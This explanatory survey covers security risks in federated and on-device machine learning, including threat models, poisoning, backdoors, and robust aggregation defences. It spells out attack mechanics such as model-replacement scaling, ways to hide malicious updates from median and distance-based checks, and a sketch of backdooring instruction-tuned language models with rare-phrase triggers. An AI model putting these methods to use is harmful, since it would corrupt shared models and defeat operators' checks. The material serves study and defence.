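# Security risks of federated and on-device machine learning, and the standards that address them

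## How federated and on-device learning work, and who can attack them

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters (an update). A central server combines the updates into a new version of the global model and sends it out again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. People type passwords and private messages on their phones, and a company that wants better text prediction may have good reasons not to collect them.

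In on-device machine learning, a developer trains a model by any method and then ships it to run on the user's own phone, car or camera. Products often combine this with federated learning. For example, a keyboard's language model may learn from many phones and then run on all of them. Both techniques put part of the system on hardware that the operator does not control.

### One round of federated averaging

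Training proceeds in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a round into five steps:

1. The server picks a set of clients from those that qualify at that moment. A phone typically checks in only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The server sends each chosen client the current global model and a program for training it.
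3. Each client trains on its local data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. The program works out how the error on a small batch of examples would change with each parameter (the gradient), shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch.
4. The clients return their updates. Once enough have arrived, the server may drop the stragglers.
5. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the global model.

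The standard rule for combining updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each client by the amount of data it holds. Write *w<sub>t</sub>* for the parameters of the global model at the start of round *t*, *w<sub>t+1</sub><sup>k</sup>* for the parameters that client *k* reaches after local training, *n<sub>k</sub>* for its number of training examples, and *n* for the total over the *m* clients in the round. Then

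$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t .$$

McMahan and colleagues write the rule as an average of the clients' trained models. Averaging the clients' updates and adding the result to the previous global model gives the same answer, because the averaging weights add up to one.

For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Local training changes the parameter to 2.4 on the first client, 1.8 on the second and 2.1 on the third, so their updates are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. The server weights each update by the client's share of the examples, which is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.04 − 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.04, so the new global parameter is 2.04. For a real model, the server repeats this calculation for each of the thousands or millions of parameters.

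The server in this example accepts the updates and example counts without checking them. If the first client reports 9,100 examples instead of 100, its weight rises from 10% to 91% and the parameter moves to about 2.36.

Averaging separately trained neural networks can produce a better model if the networks start from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate samples of 600 images. With the same starting parameters, the average of the two models had a clearly lower error on the full dataset than either model alone, but with different random starting parameters it was a bad model. Federated averaging relies on this effect by starting every client in a round from the same global model. It also lets clients take many training steps between messages, which in McMahan and colleagues' experiments cut the number of communication rounds by a factor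 of 10 to 100 compared with sending a gradient after every step.

FedAvg is still in use. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen federated learning platforms and simulators from industry and universities. All fourteen offer FedAvg, but only three list any combining rule designed to resist malicious updates.

### Cross-device and cross-silo learning

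Cross-device learning uses very many unreliable devices. Avent and colleagues estimate, to an order of magnitude, that a typical population has a million to ten billion devices and that the server selects 50 to 5,000 of them per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds. They expect at least 5% of the devices in a round to drop out because the owner picks up the phone or the wi-fi fails. Most devices take part only once in a given task, and the server does not address devices by a persistent identifier.

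Cross-silo learning runs among a few known institutions, such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues put the usual number at 2 to 100, and *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) also gives an upper limit of about a hundred. The machines are almost always online and can be identified individually, and the same institutions can take part in round after round. An attacker cannot easily add a fake institution, but a compromised one takes part in a large share of the rounds.

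The data can also be divided in two ways. In a horizontal split, such as the one among phones, each participant holds complete records with the same kinds of information about different people. Data held by institutions can instead be split vertically, with each institution holding different information about the same people. For example, a bank and a shop in the same town may share many customers, but the bank holds their account histories and the shop holds their purchase records. Neither has all the data the joint model needs for even one customer, so they exchange intermediate results of the calculation, and the averaging formula above does not apply.

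In either setting, the clients' datasets usually differ in content and size. The literature calls such data "non-IID", for not independent and identically distributed. McMahan and colleagues designed federated averaging for uneven data and found it robust in their tests. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, therefore goes too far in stating that federated learning needs identically distributed data to perform well. Still, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the experimental literature, reports that accuracy on a common image benchmark drops when clients hold different categories of picture. For security, the main consequence is that honest updates differ widely, which makes a malicious one somewhat harder to detect.

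The ETSI report is informative, which means it describes threats and remedies but does not require any remedy. A normative document sets requirements against which an assessor can judge conformity.

### Systems in use

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes both the older federated system for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, and the one Google has now put into production. To train a Japanese language model on the older system, the server ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 35.5 million phones were available at some point, and 8.5 million of them contributed.

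Those phones sent gradients, which Google protected with secure aggregation and differential privacy. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the gradients to the server. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit, called the "privacy budget", on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Engineers achieve this by adding random noise, and a smaller budget means stronger protection.

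In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data, and the training runs on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that neither the rest of the system nor the machine's administrator is supposed to be able to read or alter. It can also prove to a remote party which program it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the key server's software and the policy that names the programs allowed to process the data. The key server then releases decryption keys only to those programs.

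Daly and colleagues compared an English model from this system with the production model in a live test, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new model did equally well on measures such as typing speed, used about a third of the privacy budget, and took three weeks to train instead of two months. So far the models have been small, with at most 10 million parameters. The change is also recent. *How to DP-fy Your Data (2025)*, a guide to privacy-preserving synthetic data, still described TEE-based training as a promising prospect, with statistics on keyboard use as the main application in production.

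This design broadens the meaning of "federated". Avent and colleagues defined federated learning by the fact that raw data stays with the client. In 2024, Google revised its definition to require instead that clients keep control over their data and over the programs that may use it. An attacker who controls a phone can no longer submit a crafted update, only crafted training data. But the privacy of the uploads now depends on the TEE, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations.

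Other systems keep more of the original design. Daly and colleagues mention Apple's, which has contributed to speech recognition in Siri and to the QuickType keyboard. They also mention Meta's Papaya, in which devices compute gradients whenever they are ready and a server-side TEE combines them. The cross-silo systems they cite include one that trains on the medical records of several hospitals and a fraud-detection project among banks, built on NVIDIA's FLARE framework.

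### The path of an on-device model

A finished model goes only from the developer to the devices. The developer tests it, tries it on a fraction of devices, and then releases it in stages, as Avent and colleagues describe. This process is the same whether or not the training was federated. The developer's server sends out a file containing the network's structure and parameter values, either inside the app or as a later download. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters takes up 40 megabytes.

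The file is then stored on the phone. When the app needs a prediction, a runtime library loads the parameters into memory, and the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated accelerator combines them with the input. The privacy benefit is that the input never has to leave the phone, but the parameters are now on the phone too. A developer can encrypt the stored file, but an ordinary processor has to work on decrypted values, so the decrypted parameters are in memory while the model runs.

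According to Avent and colleagues, an attacker who has partly compromised a device has black-box access to the model, meaning they can feed it inputs and observe its outputs. One who fully controls the device has white-box access and can also read the model's parameters. The operator of a cloud service can count queries and cut off a suspicious customer, but the owner of a phone can keep querying an on-device model with the network switched off.

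A conventional federated client is similarly exposed during training. The server sends it an unfinished global model in each round it joins. The app never shows the user that model's predictions, but someone who controls the phone can read the model itself.

### Attackers and what they can reach

McMahan and colleagues argued that federated learning can limit the attack surface to the device, whereas central collection exposes both the device and the cloud. They added that clients must still trust the server to some extent. Avent and colleagues later put much more emphasis on this trust, since whoever controls an unprotected server can read every update in every round.

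An honest-but-curious (or semi-honest) server operator runs the protocol correctly but studies whatever it receives. A malicious operator also departs from the protocol, for instance by sending one client a specially altered model. Security proofs for one case do not automatically apply to the other. The table assumes a conventional federated system without secure aggregation or TEEs, and its last row covers a finished model on a device.

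| Attacker | What they see | What they can change | What they might want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client | Own data; the global model in each round joined | Own training data, update and claimed example count | To spoil or steer the model, or to learn about other clients' data |
| One person running many false clients | The global model in many more rounds | Many updates at once, hence a larger share of the average | To outweigh honest clients, or to make a false update look common |
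| Server operator who follows the protocol but snoops | Every update, in all rounds | Nothing | To learn what individual clients' data contain |
| Server operator who deviates from the protocol | Every update, in all rounds | The choice of clients, the model sent to each, the averaging | To force more private data out of the updates, or to manipulate the model |
| Eavesdropper on the network | All traffic if it is unencrypted; otherwise its timing, volume and endpoints | Nothing by listening alone | Private data, the model, or the identity of participants |
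| The device's own user | Inputs and outputs; with full control, the parameters | The inputs, the stored model file and the app around it | To copy the model, fool it or remove its restrictions |

These attackers can also work together. *Setup Once, Secure Always (2025)* proposes a secure aggregation protocol, and its threat model includes malicious users who collude with the server to expose another user's model.

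In a Sybil attack, the attacker runs many false clients. This suits the cross-device setting, where the server has no lasting identity by which to recognise a participant, but the attacker needs a large number of clients there. If the older Gboard system had chosen phones uniformly from the 35.5 million available, an attacker would have needed about 355,000 phones to get 1% of the places. In a small simulation by Chen and colleagues, where the server draws 10 clients at random from 100, an attacker must control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of at least four malicious clients in a round. Many published attacks assume that the attacker's clients take part in every round.

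In practice, selection is not uniform. Daly and colleagues found that the older system was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, which would favour an attacker who kept many phones constantly charging. In the English-language run, a phone could contribute at most once every six days, which would cap the advantage if the attacker's phones followed the limit.

The main attacks are poisoning, backdoors, gradient inversion, membership inference and model extraction. Poisoning corrupts training data or updates so that the global model fails or misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden misbehaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from the update they produced. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that can be damaging if the dataset covers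 patients with one disease. Model extraction copies a model's parameters or behaviour without permission. The usual server-side defence against poisoning is robust aggregation, a family of rules for combining updates that are meant to limit the influence of malicious ones.

### Ordinary software and network attacks

A federated system is also a distributed computer system, and an attacker can target its accounts, message formats and network links without knowing any machine learning. ETSI describes a malicious client that attacks other clients' network connections so that their updates never reach the server. In the three-client example above, disconnecting the largest client raises the first client's weight from 10% to 25% and the second's from 30% to 75%. The parameter then falls to 1.95 instead of rising to 2.04, even though both remaining clients sent honest updates. ETSI also considers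 an attacker who breaks into the server and makes it send out old models, so that clients repeat useless work.

Software flaws can be worse. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes an authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key in the web dashboard of FLARE, the framework behind the banks' fraud-detection project. The software relies on an identifier that the requester supplies, without properly checking whether the requester has a right to that record. An attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without logging in, and the consequences could include tampering with data and running code. The flaw affects all versions before 2.7.2, and NVIDIA rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The day after publication, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation, but judged that attackers could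 automate the attack.

NVIDIA published a related entry, *CVE-2026-24186* (2026), on the same day, with a rating of 8.8. The flaw is in the code that unpacks messages in FLARE's own format, FOBS. A malicious message can make the receiving machine run the attacker's code. The attacker needs only low-level privileges, which an ordinary participant in a training project might well have. Robust aggregation does not stop this attack, because the attacker's code runs while the software is unpacking the message, before there is an update to average.

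## How malicious clients corrupt the shared model

A malicious client can damage the global model without exploiting a software flaw, by taking part in training like any other client and returning a harmful update in the correct format. The server cannot check the update against the data used to produce it, because that data stays on the client.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who poisons data changes some training examples and then runs the normal training program on them. The simplest method is label flipping, where the attacker gives examples the wrong labels. In a digit-recognition task, the attacker could label every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8 and so on. The local model learns these errors, and its update carries them to the server.

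An attacker who poisons updates also controls the training program. They can train for longer than the server specified, train towards a different goal, or write numbers directly into the update. In a sign-flipping attack, for example, the attacker trains as instructed and then reverses the sign of every parameter change. The update has a normal length but pushes the model towards higher error.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) found that attackers who control the updates clients send need far fewer clients than attackers who control only the training data. In one task, 83,293 Reddit users jointly trained a model to predict the next word, with 100 users per round. An attacker who poisoned updates needed 0.01% of the users, about 8 people, to make the model complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word half the time. An attacker who poisoned only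 data needed 400 users according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results section. In an image task, controlling the updates of 1% of clients worked as well as poisoning the data of 20%.

In Google's newer system, which is based on trusted execution environments (TEEs), attackers can corrupt the model only by poisoning the training data. If data poisoning remains less effective than tampering with model updates, attackers would need to control many more phones than before.

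In *PoiCGAN*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) nevertheless consider data poisoning the more practical threat, because it requires fewer privileges and the server is less likely to detect it. In their attack on a system that sorts factory images, the attacker trains an image generator to produce pictures that look like one class but carry the label of another, then adds them to the local training data. They report an average success rate 83.97% higher than that of earlier attacks, while overall accuracy fell by less than 8.87%. However, an operator who monitors accuracy might well notice a loss near the top of that range.

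### Ruined accuracy and backdoors

Some attackers only want the model to fail. Researchers call this an untargeted or "Byzantine" attack. "Byzantine" is an older term for participants in a computer network that behave arbitrarily. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, consider this goal uninteresting because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the server will detect the drop in accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that a broken model can also drive honest participants away, which a saboteur might want.

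A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so a normal test does not reveal it. Researchers therefore report both accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output.

The trigger can be a pattern of pixels, such as a small bright square in the corner of a picture, which the attacker has to add to each picture before the model processes it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues focused on semantic backdoors, which respond to ordinary features of an unedited input. One of their image models classified green cars as birds, and one of their language models completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An attacker who planted a semantic backdoor in a vision model for cars could make every car using it classify a particular advertisement as a stop sign, without physical access to the cars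 or the billboards.

### Model replacement

An update trained on backdoored examples usually has little effect by itself, because the server averages it with updates from many honest clients. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, backdoors planted this way soon disappeared from the global model. They proposed model replacement, in which the attacker scales up the update so that the average becomes the model the attacker wants.

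Suppose ten clients with equal weights take part in a round. As before, *w<sub>t</sub>* stands for the current global model and Δ<sub>k</sub> for the update from client *k*. The server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\Delta_k .$$

Client 10 is the attacker. They have trained a backdoored model *w\** and want it to become the next global model. Setting the left side equal to *w\** and solving for the attacker's update gives

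$$\Delta_{10} = 10\,(w^{*}-w_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{9}\Delta_k .$$

The attacker cannot see the nine honest updates, but when the global model is close to convergence, they pull in different directions and roughly cancel out. The attacker can then ignore their sum and submit 10(*w\** − *w<sub>t</sub>*), where *w\** is the model the attacker wants and *w<sub>t</sub>* is the current global model. The factor of ten offsets the server's division by ten when it averages the updates.

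For example, suppose the model has one parameter, currently 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 3.0. The server averages the attacker's update with nine honest ones, so an update of +1.0 would move the parameter by only 0.1. The attacker instead sends +10, which moves it by 1.0. If the honest updates add up to 0.2, they move it by another 0.02, and the result is 3.02, almost exactly what the attacker wanted.

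When the server gives clients unequal weights, an attacker divides its update by its own share of the total weight. A client with 10% of the weight multiplies its update by ten, and one with 50% doubles it. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) uses this scaling to undo training that had made a global model resistant to deliberately misleading inputs. If the server bases weights on the example counts that clients report, without checking them, an attacker can claim a huge dataset and hardly enlarge its update.

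The right factor also depends on how far the server moves the model in each round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in both of their tasks. In the word task, the server took the plain average of 100 updates. In the image task, it averaged ten but moved the global model only a tenth of the way towards that average. An attacker who does not know the factor can raise it each round and check whether the backdoor has appeared in the model the server sends back.

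In the image task, a single attacker raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in one round, without reducing accuracy on other images. The success rate then declined gradually. Poisoned data alone had no such effect in one round. However, the test was narrow, because it used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three pictures, none of which the attacker had trained on.

The price of model replacement is visibility. If an honest update and the attacker's original one have similar lengths, the enlarged update is about ten times as long as the others, and a server that can inspect individual updates will easily spot it. (Secure aggregation would hide it.) Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested two ways round this. If the server only checks length, the attacker can enlarge the update up to the permitted limit and accept a partial replacement. Otherwise, the attacker can train the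 backdoored model with a penalty for looking unusual:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha\,\text{loss}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}_{\text{anomaly}} .$$

The task term covers normal and backdoored examples. The anomaly term measures how suspicious the model would look to the server's detector, so the attacker has to know or guess what the detector checks. A smaller α gives more weight to stealth and less to the backdoor.

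Researchers disagree on how realistic the attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic than poisoning the model gradually over many rounds. Chen and colleagues report that enlarging updates noticeably reduced accuracy on normal inputs, and conclude that a practical attacker should never do it. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who used different data and settings, reported that accuracy stayed intact.

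### Hiding within the normal spread of updates

Honest updates differ from one another, and an attacker can hide malicious updates within that variation. Baruch and colleagues proposed shifting every parameter by an amount small enough that an honest client might have produced it. If the malicious clients all make the same shift in each round, the errors accumulate.

The attacker first estimates, for each parameter, the mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) of the honest clients' values. The attacker cannot see those values, so they base the estimates on what their own clients would have produced by honest training. All the malicious clients then report μ + *z*σ. The attacker must choose a *z* large enough to do harm but small enough to get past a server that relies on the median (the middle value when all the values are put in order).

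Baruch and colleagues give an example with 50 clients, 24 of them malicious. A majority is 26, so the median will coincide with the malicious value if two honest clients report values further out. Two clients are 4% of 50, and about 4% of values in a normal distribution lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so they place the malicious value at that distance (*z* = 1.75). But only 26 of the clients are honest, and 4% of 26 is only about one client. Applying the same rule to the honest clients alone gives a *z* of about 1.4. In their experiments, Baruch and colleagues used a *z* of 1.5 or less.

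On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the model reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of the clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, accuracy fell by between 45% and 66% of that value under three robust aggregation rules. It fell by only 28% under plain averaging (FedAvg), because the honest clients diluted the shift. The attack therefore exposes a weakness of the robust rules more than of FedAvg, which remains open to cruder attacks such as model replacement.

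The same method can plant a backdoor. The attacker trains a backdoored model, then moves any parameter too far from the mean back into the permitted range. With 12 malicious clients out of 51 and a range of 0.2 standard deviations, the backdoor worked on 81% to 95% of triggered CIFAR-10 images under the three robust rules, but on 7% under plain averaging. With a more aggressive setting, the backdoor reached 100% under plain averaging on handwritten digits, a much easier task.

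All of these experiments split one dataset at random among the clients, so the honest clients' data differed only by chance. Heterogeneous data probably lets the attacker alter updates more without standing out, but it also makes the mean and spread of all clients' updates harder to estimate from a few malicious clients.

Min-Max, an attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, looks at the distance between whole updates instead of treating each parameter separately. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the attacker searches for a harmful update *u* that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

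$$\max_i \lVert u-\Delta_i\rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert .$$

Suppose two honest updates are one unit apart. A malicious update at the third corner of an equilateral triangle is also one unit from each of them, so it passes a test based on the distance between updates. But it pulls the model in a direction that neither honest update does. Real models have far more than two dimensions, so there are many more such directions.

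The original attack requires honest clients' updates as input. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the submission deadline. In their own test software, attackers can use only each other's updates.

### Backdoors that last

After the attacker stops, honest clients' training gradually overwrites the backdoor. How quickly this happens depends partly on the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. They suspected that green cars were more like the honest clients' pictures, so honest training was more likely to correct the error. In their language model, word embeddings (lists of numbers that each represent a word) made up 94% of the parameters, and clients changed only the embeddings of words in their own data.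 A backdoor triggered by a sentence of rare words could therefore survive for a long time.

EdgeCase, a 2020 attack, plants a backdoor using rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have, so normal training seldom corrects the backdoor and normal testing seldom reveals it. In Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack, the attacker identifies the parameters that honest training changes most and puts the backdoor in other parameters, where honest training is less likely to overwrite it.

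*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) combines a realistic trigger with a version of this technique. The attacker uses image-editing software to add sunglasses to portraits, then trains a hair-colour classifier to give the wrong answer whenever someone wears them. On traffic signs, the trigger is a small blue cap above a stop sign. In both cases, someone could set off the backdoor with a physical object. The training objective rewards correct answers on clean images and the chosen error on edited ones, and penalises updates that move far from the global model. Herath and colleagues report high success rates under FedAvg and several robust rules, with accuracy on clean images close to normal. But they assume that 10% to 20% of clients are malicious, which would be a very large number of phones in a consumer system.

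The gradual loss of a backdoor could itself serve as a defence. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which outside trainers take turns updating a model. In its analysis, the attacker needs a certain number of malicious steps in a row to plant the backdoor, and honest steps then gradually remove it. If the owner also checks about 10% of the steps and penalises trainers it catches, the attacker's chance of success tends to zero. These results do not transfer directly to federated averaging, where the server mixes honest and malicious updates in the same round. They also assume that the attacker does not know when training will end. An attacker who did could plant the backdoor in the last few rounds, leaving honest clients no time to remove it.

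### Splitting a trigger or adding attackers

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed dividing a trigger among several malicious clients. Each client trains on one piece, such as one of four short bars near the corner of an image, and the attacker later uses all four bars together. The researchers reported that this distributed backdoor attack (DBA) was stronger, longer lasting and harder to detect than an attack by one client with the complete trigger. Many later attacks used the idea, and DBA became a standard test for defences.

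Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) point out in *SoK*, a systematic review with new experiments, that the comparison changed two things at once, since DBA split the trigger and also used four attackers instead of one. None of the nineteen studies they reviewed compared split and complete triggers with the same number of attackers.

Lian and colleagues ran that comparison with one attacker using the complete trigger, four attackers all using it, and four attackers each using a different piece. Their main experiments had 100 clients with heterogeneous data, and the server drew ten per round. In all, they planned 875 training runs, of which 20 did not finish.

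Using more than one attacker raised the success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. In a partial repeat of Xie and colleagues' own setting, the split trigger's success rate after 100 honest rounds was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who submitted one malicious update. But four attackers with the complete trigger exceeded that single attacker's rate by 22.8 points. One attacker who submitted four malicious updates came within 6.1 points of the four, so the benefit came mainly from the number of malicious updates.

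Splitting the trigger can still help the attack if the pieces are far apart. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, a split trigger with one bar in each corner of the image was 16.6 points more successful than the complete trigger, while one with the bars close together, as in the original attack, was 9.6 points less successful. The corner version was also harder to remove. After Lian and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model for a likely trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it, the corner version still worked on 58.4% of triggered images, compared with 35.4% for the complete trigger.

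Lian and colleagues also found that when a model is trained on separate pieces of a trigger, the attack can work without all of them. The best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the complete trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. A defence could in principle block the complete trigger and leave a working piece behind, although the researchers saw no case of this in their repair tests.

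These results cover only small patches in images, with five repetitions of each setting. Lian and colleagues added the corner and repair experiments after seeing the main results, and describe them as exploratory. The effect of adding attackers is much better supported because it appeared in every repetition.

### False clients and free-riders

If the number of malicious updates matters most, fake clients help an attacker. They raise the chance that the server selects at least one of them, and those selected in the same round can share the scaling needed for model replacement. If the attacker controls four of the ten clients in a round, each can multiply its update by 2.5 instead of ten, which makes the update far less conspicuous.

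Registering a false client may also be much cheaper than breaking into a real phone. But a false client has no real user data, which some attacks need. Baruch and colleagues' method, for instance, works only if the attacker can estimate what honest updates look like. In a cross-silo project, collusion between real institutions is a more plausible threat.

A free-rider is a client that tries to get the finished model without contributing to it. It downloads the global model in each round and returns the same parameters, perhaps with a little random noise to make the update look real. It may do this to save computing power or to avoid revealing anything about its data.

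Free-riding can distort the model even if the free-rider intends no harm. In the example from the previous section, three clients held 100, 300 and 600 examples and sent updates of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. If the second client sends zero but still claims its 300 examples, the weighted sum rises from 0.04 to 0.10. The new parameter is then 2.10 instead of 2.04, because the combined update leaves out what the second client's data would have contributed. If all the clients had similar data, the main effect would be slower training.

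Liu and colleagues mention a defence that monitors clients' behaviour after a single iteration to detect those that make up updates instead of training. It might catch careless free-riders as well as attackers.

### How often an attacker gets into a round

An attacker can act only when the server selects one of their clients. Suppose 5 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random. The chance that it draws only honest clients is

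$$\frac{\binom{95}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.584 ,$$

so at least one attacker takes part in about 42% of rounds. Having several attackers in the same round is much less likely:

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Average number in a round of ten | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 11% |
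| 69 | 6.9 | nearly 100% | 99% |

Chen and colleagues' figure of 71 malicious clients, mentioned earlier, is correct if the server can draw the same client twice in a round. In practice the server picks ten different clients, and 69 malicious clients are enough to give a 99% chance that it picks at least four of them in a round. The difference does not affect their argument that an attack requiring four participants in every round is unrealistic. With 5 malicious clients, the server would pick four of them in about one round in 3,900.

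Their second calculation is less convincing. They put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001% (0.1 to the fifth power) and call it almost impossible. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five particular rounds. An attacker with 5 clients only needs the server to pick at least one of them in each round, and the chance of that happening in all five rounds is about 1.2%. Over 500 rounds, such an attacker could expect to have a client picked in three or four stretches of at least five consecutive rounds, though they could not choose when.

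A consumer system is far larger. If the older Gboard system had chosen phones uniformly, an attacker with 100 phones would have taken part about 55 times over the whole Japanese training run. Each update would have been one of 6,500 averaged together, so under a plain average the attacker would have had to multiply an update by 6,500 to replace the model completely.

### Attacks under more realistic conditions

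Many papers report attacks that succeed almost every time. Chen and colleagues tested whether such results hold in less favourable conditions, after a 2022 study of production systems raised similar doubts. They simulated 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and drew ten at random each round. The server used FedAvg with no defence against poisoning.

The experiments used six datasets. Two contained images (CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST's handwritten characters), two contained text (AG News and IMDB film reviews), and two contained tables (Texas100 hospital records and Purchase100 shopping histories). In the "ideal" setting, clients had equal computing power, reliable connections and evenly mixed data, except that FEMNIST kept its natural division by writer. In the "practical" setting, the data differed between clients, some devices trained less than others, and some lost their connection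 before submitting an update.

Most papers report an attack's success in the final round. Chen and colleagues instead averaged the success rate over the last tenth of training and measured how much it fluctuated. They also recorded accuracy on normal inputs, since a backdoor that noticeably lowers it is hard to hide.

Several attacks almost always succeeded on many of the datasets under ideal conditions, but results varied widely under practical ones. On Texas100, EdgeCase remained consistently effective, while DBA, Neurotoxin and model replacement were much weaker. On Purchase100, model replacement was largely ineffective, and DBA had a high success rate at one particular share of malicious clients, but accuracy on normal inputs collapsed at that same share.

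Several attacks still succeeded on CIFAR-10, AG News and IMDB. Even successful attacks could fluctuate strongly during the last rounds, especially on the image and tabular datasets. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack more effective, which is harder to reconcile with Lian and colleagues' results. The two studies used different data and attacks, and only Lian and colleagues varied the number of attackers while holding everything else fixed.

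The practical setting changed the data, devices and connections together, so the comparison does not show which of them weakened an attack. Chen and colleagues' definition of a realistic attacker rules out enlarging updates, the central step of model replacement. They did not publish the scaling factors they used, so it is unclear how much that restriction contributed to the weak results for model replacement.

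The researchers also left out their results for attacks that reduce accuracy, because those results were incomplete. Their software includes attacks such as sign flipping, Min-Max and Baruch and colleagues' method, but the published evidence that idealised tests exaggerate the danger comes only from backdoor attacks.

### Poisoned language models

The two text datasets are also a small test of federated fine-tuning, in which clients adapt an existing language model to a new task. Chen and colleagues started from TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model, which the clients trained for 500 rounds to sort news articles by topic or film reviews by opinion. On both tasks, the stronger backdoors succeeded often and reduced accuracy relatively little, which makes them more worrying than the unstable attacks on shopping data.

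TinyBERT only assigned labels in these tests. Developers of chatbots and similar systems use instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of requests and good answers. In a federated version, each client would hold its own private pairs. A malicious client could add pairs in which a rare phrase always leads to an answer the attacker chose, such as insecure code or a recommendation for a certain product.

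Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already planted this type of backdoor in their much smaller word-prediction model. The attacker replaced the end of each training sequence with the trigger sentence and trained the model to predict only the final word. The varied text before the trigger taught the model to respond to it in many contexts. Because the attacker did not train the model's other predictions, the backdoored model stayed close to the original global model, which helped preserve accuracy and avoid detection.

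Instruction tuning also gives attackers a new way to split a trigger, since each malicious client could train on a different word or phrase. Lian and colleagues list this as an open problem. With images, the benefit of splitting depended on the distance between the pieces, and nobody has yet established what the equivalent of that distance is in a sentence.

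## How servers try to filter out malicious updates

The server has to assess each update by its numerical values. Most defences compare the updates in a round with one another, on the assumption that most clients are honest and that honest clients send similar updates. A few compare each update with a trusted reference. Nearly all of these defences need access to each client's individual update, which secure aggregation prevents.

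### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The coordinate-wise median uses the middle of the clients' values for each parameter instead of their average. As long as most clients are honest, the result lies within the range of the honest clients' values, however extreme the attackers' values are.

To compute a trimmed mean, the server sorts the values for each parameter, drops a fixed number from each end and averages the rest. It has to drop at least as many from each end as there are attackers in the round. The number of attackers is hard to know and changes from round to round.

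Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, looks at whole updates. Suppose *n* clients take part and at most *f* are malicious. For each update, the server calculates the squared distance to every other update and adds up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest results:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert \Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2 .$$

Here *N<sub>i</sub>* is the set of the *n* − *f* − 2 updates nearest to update *i*. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

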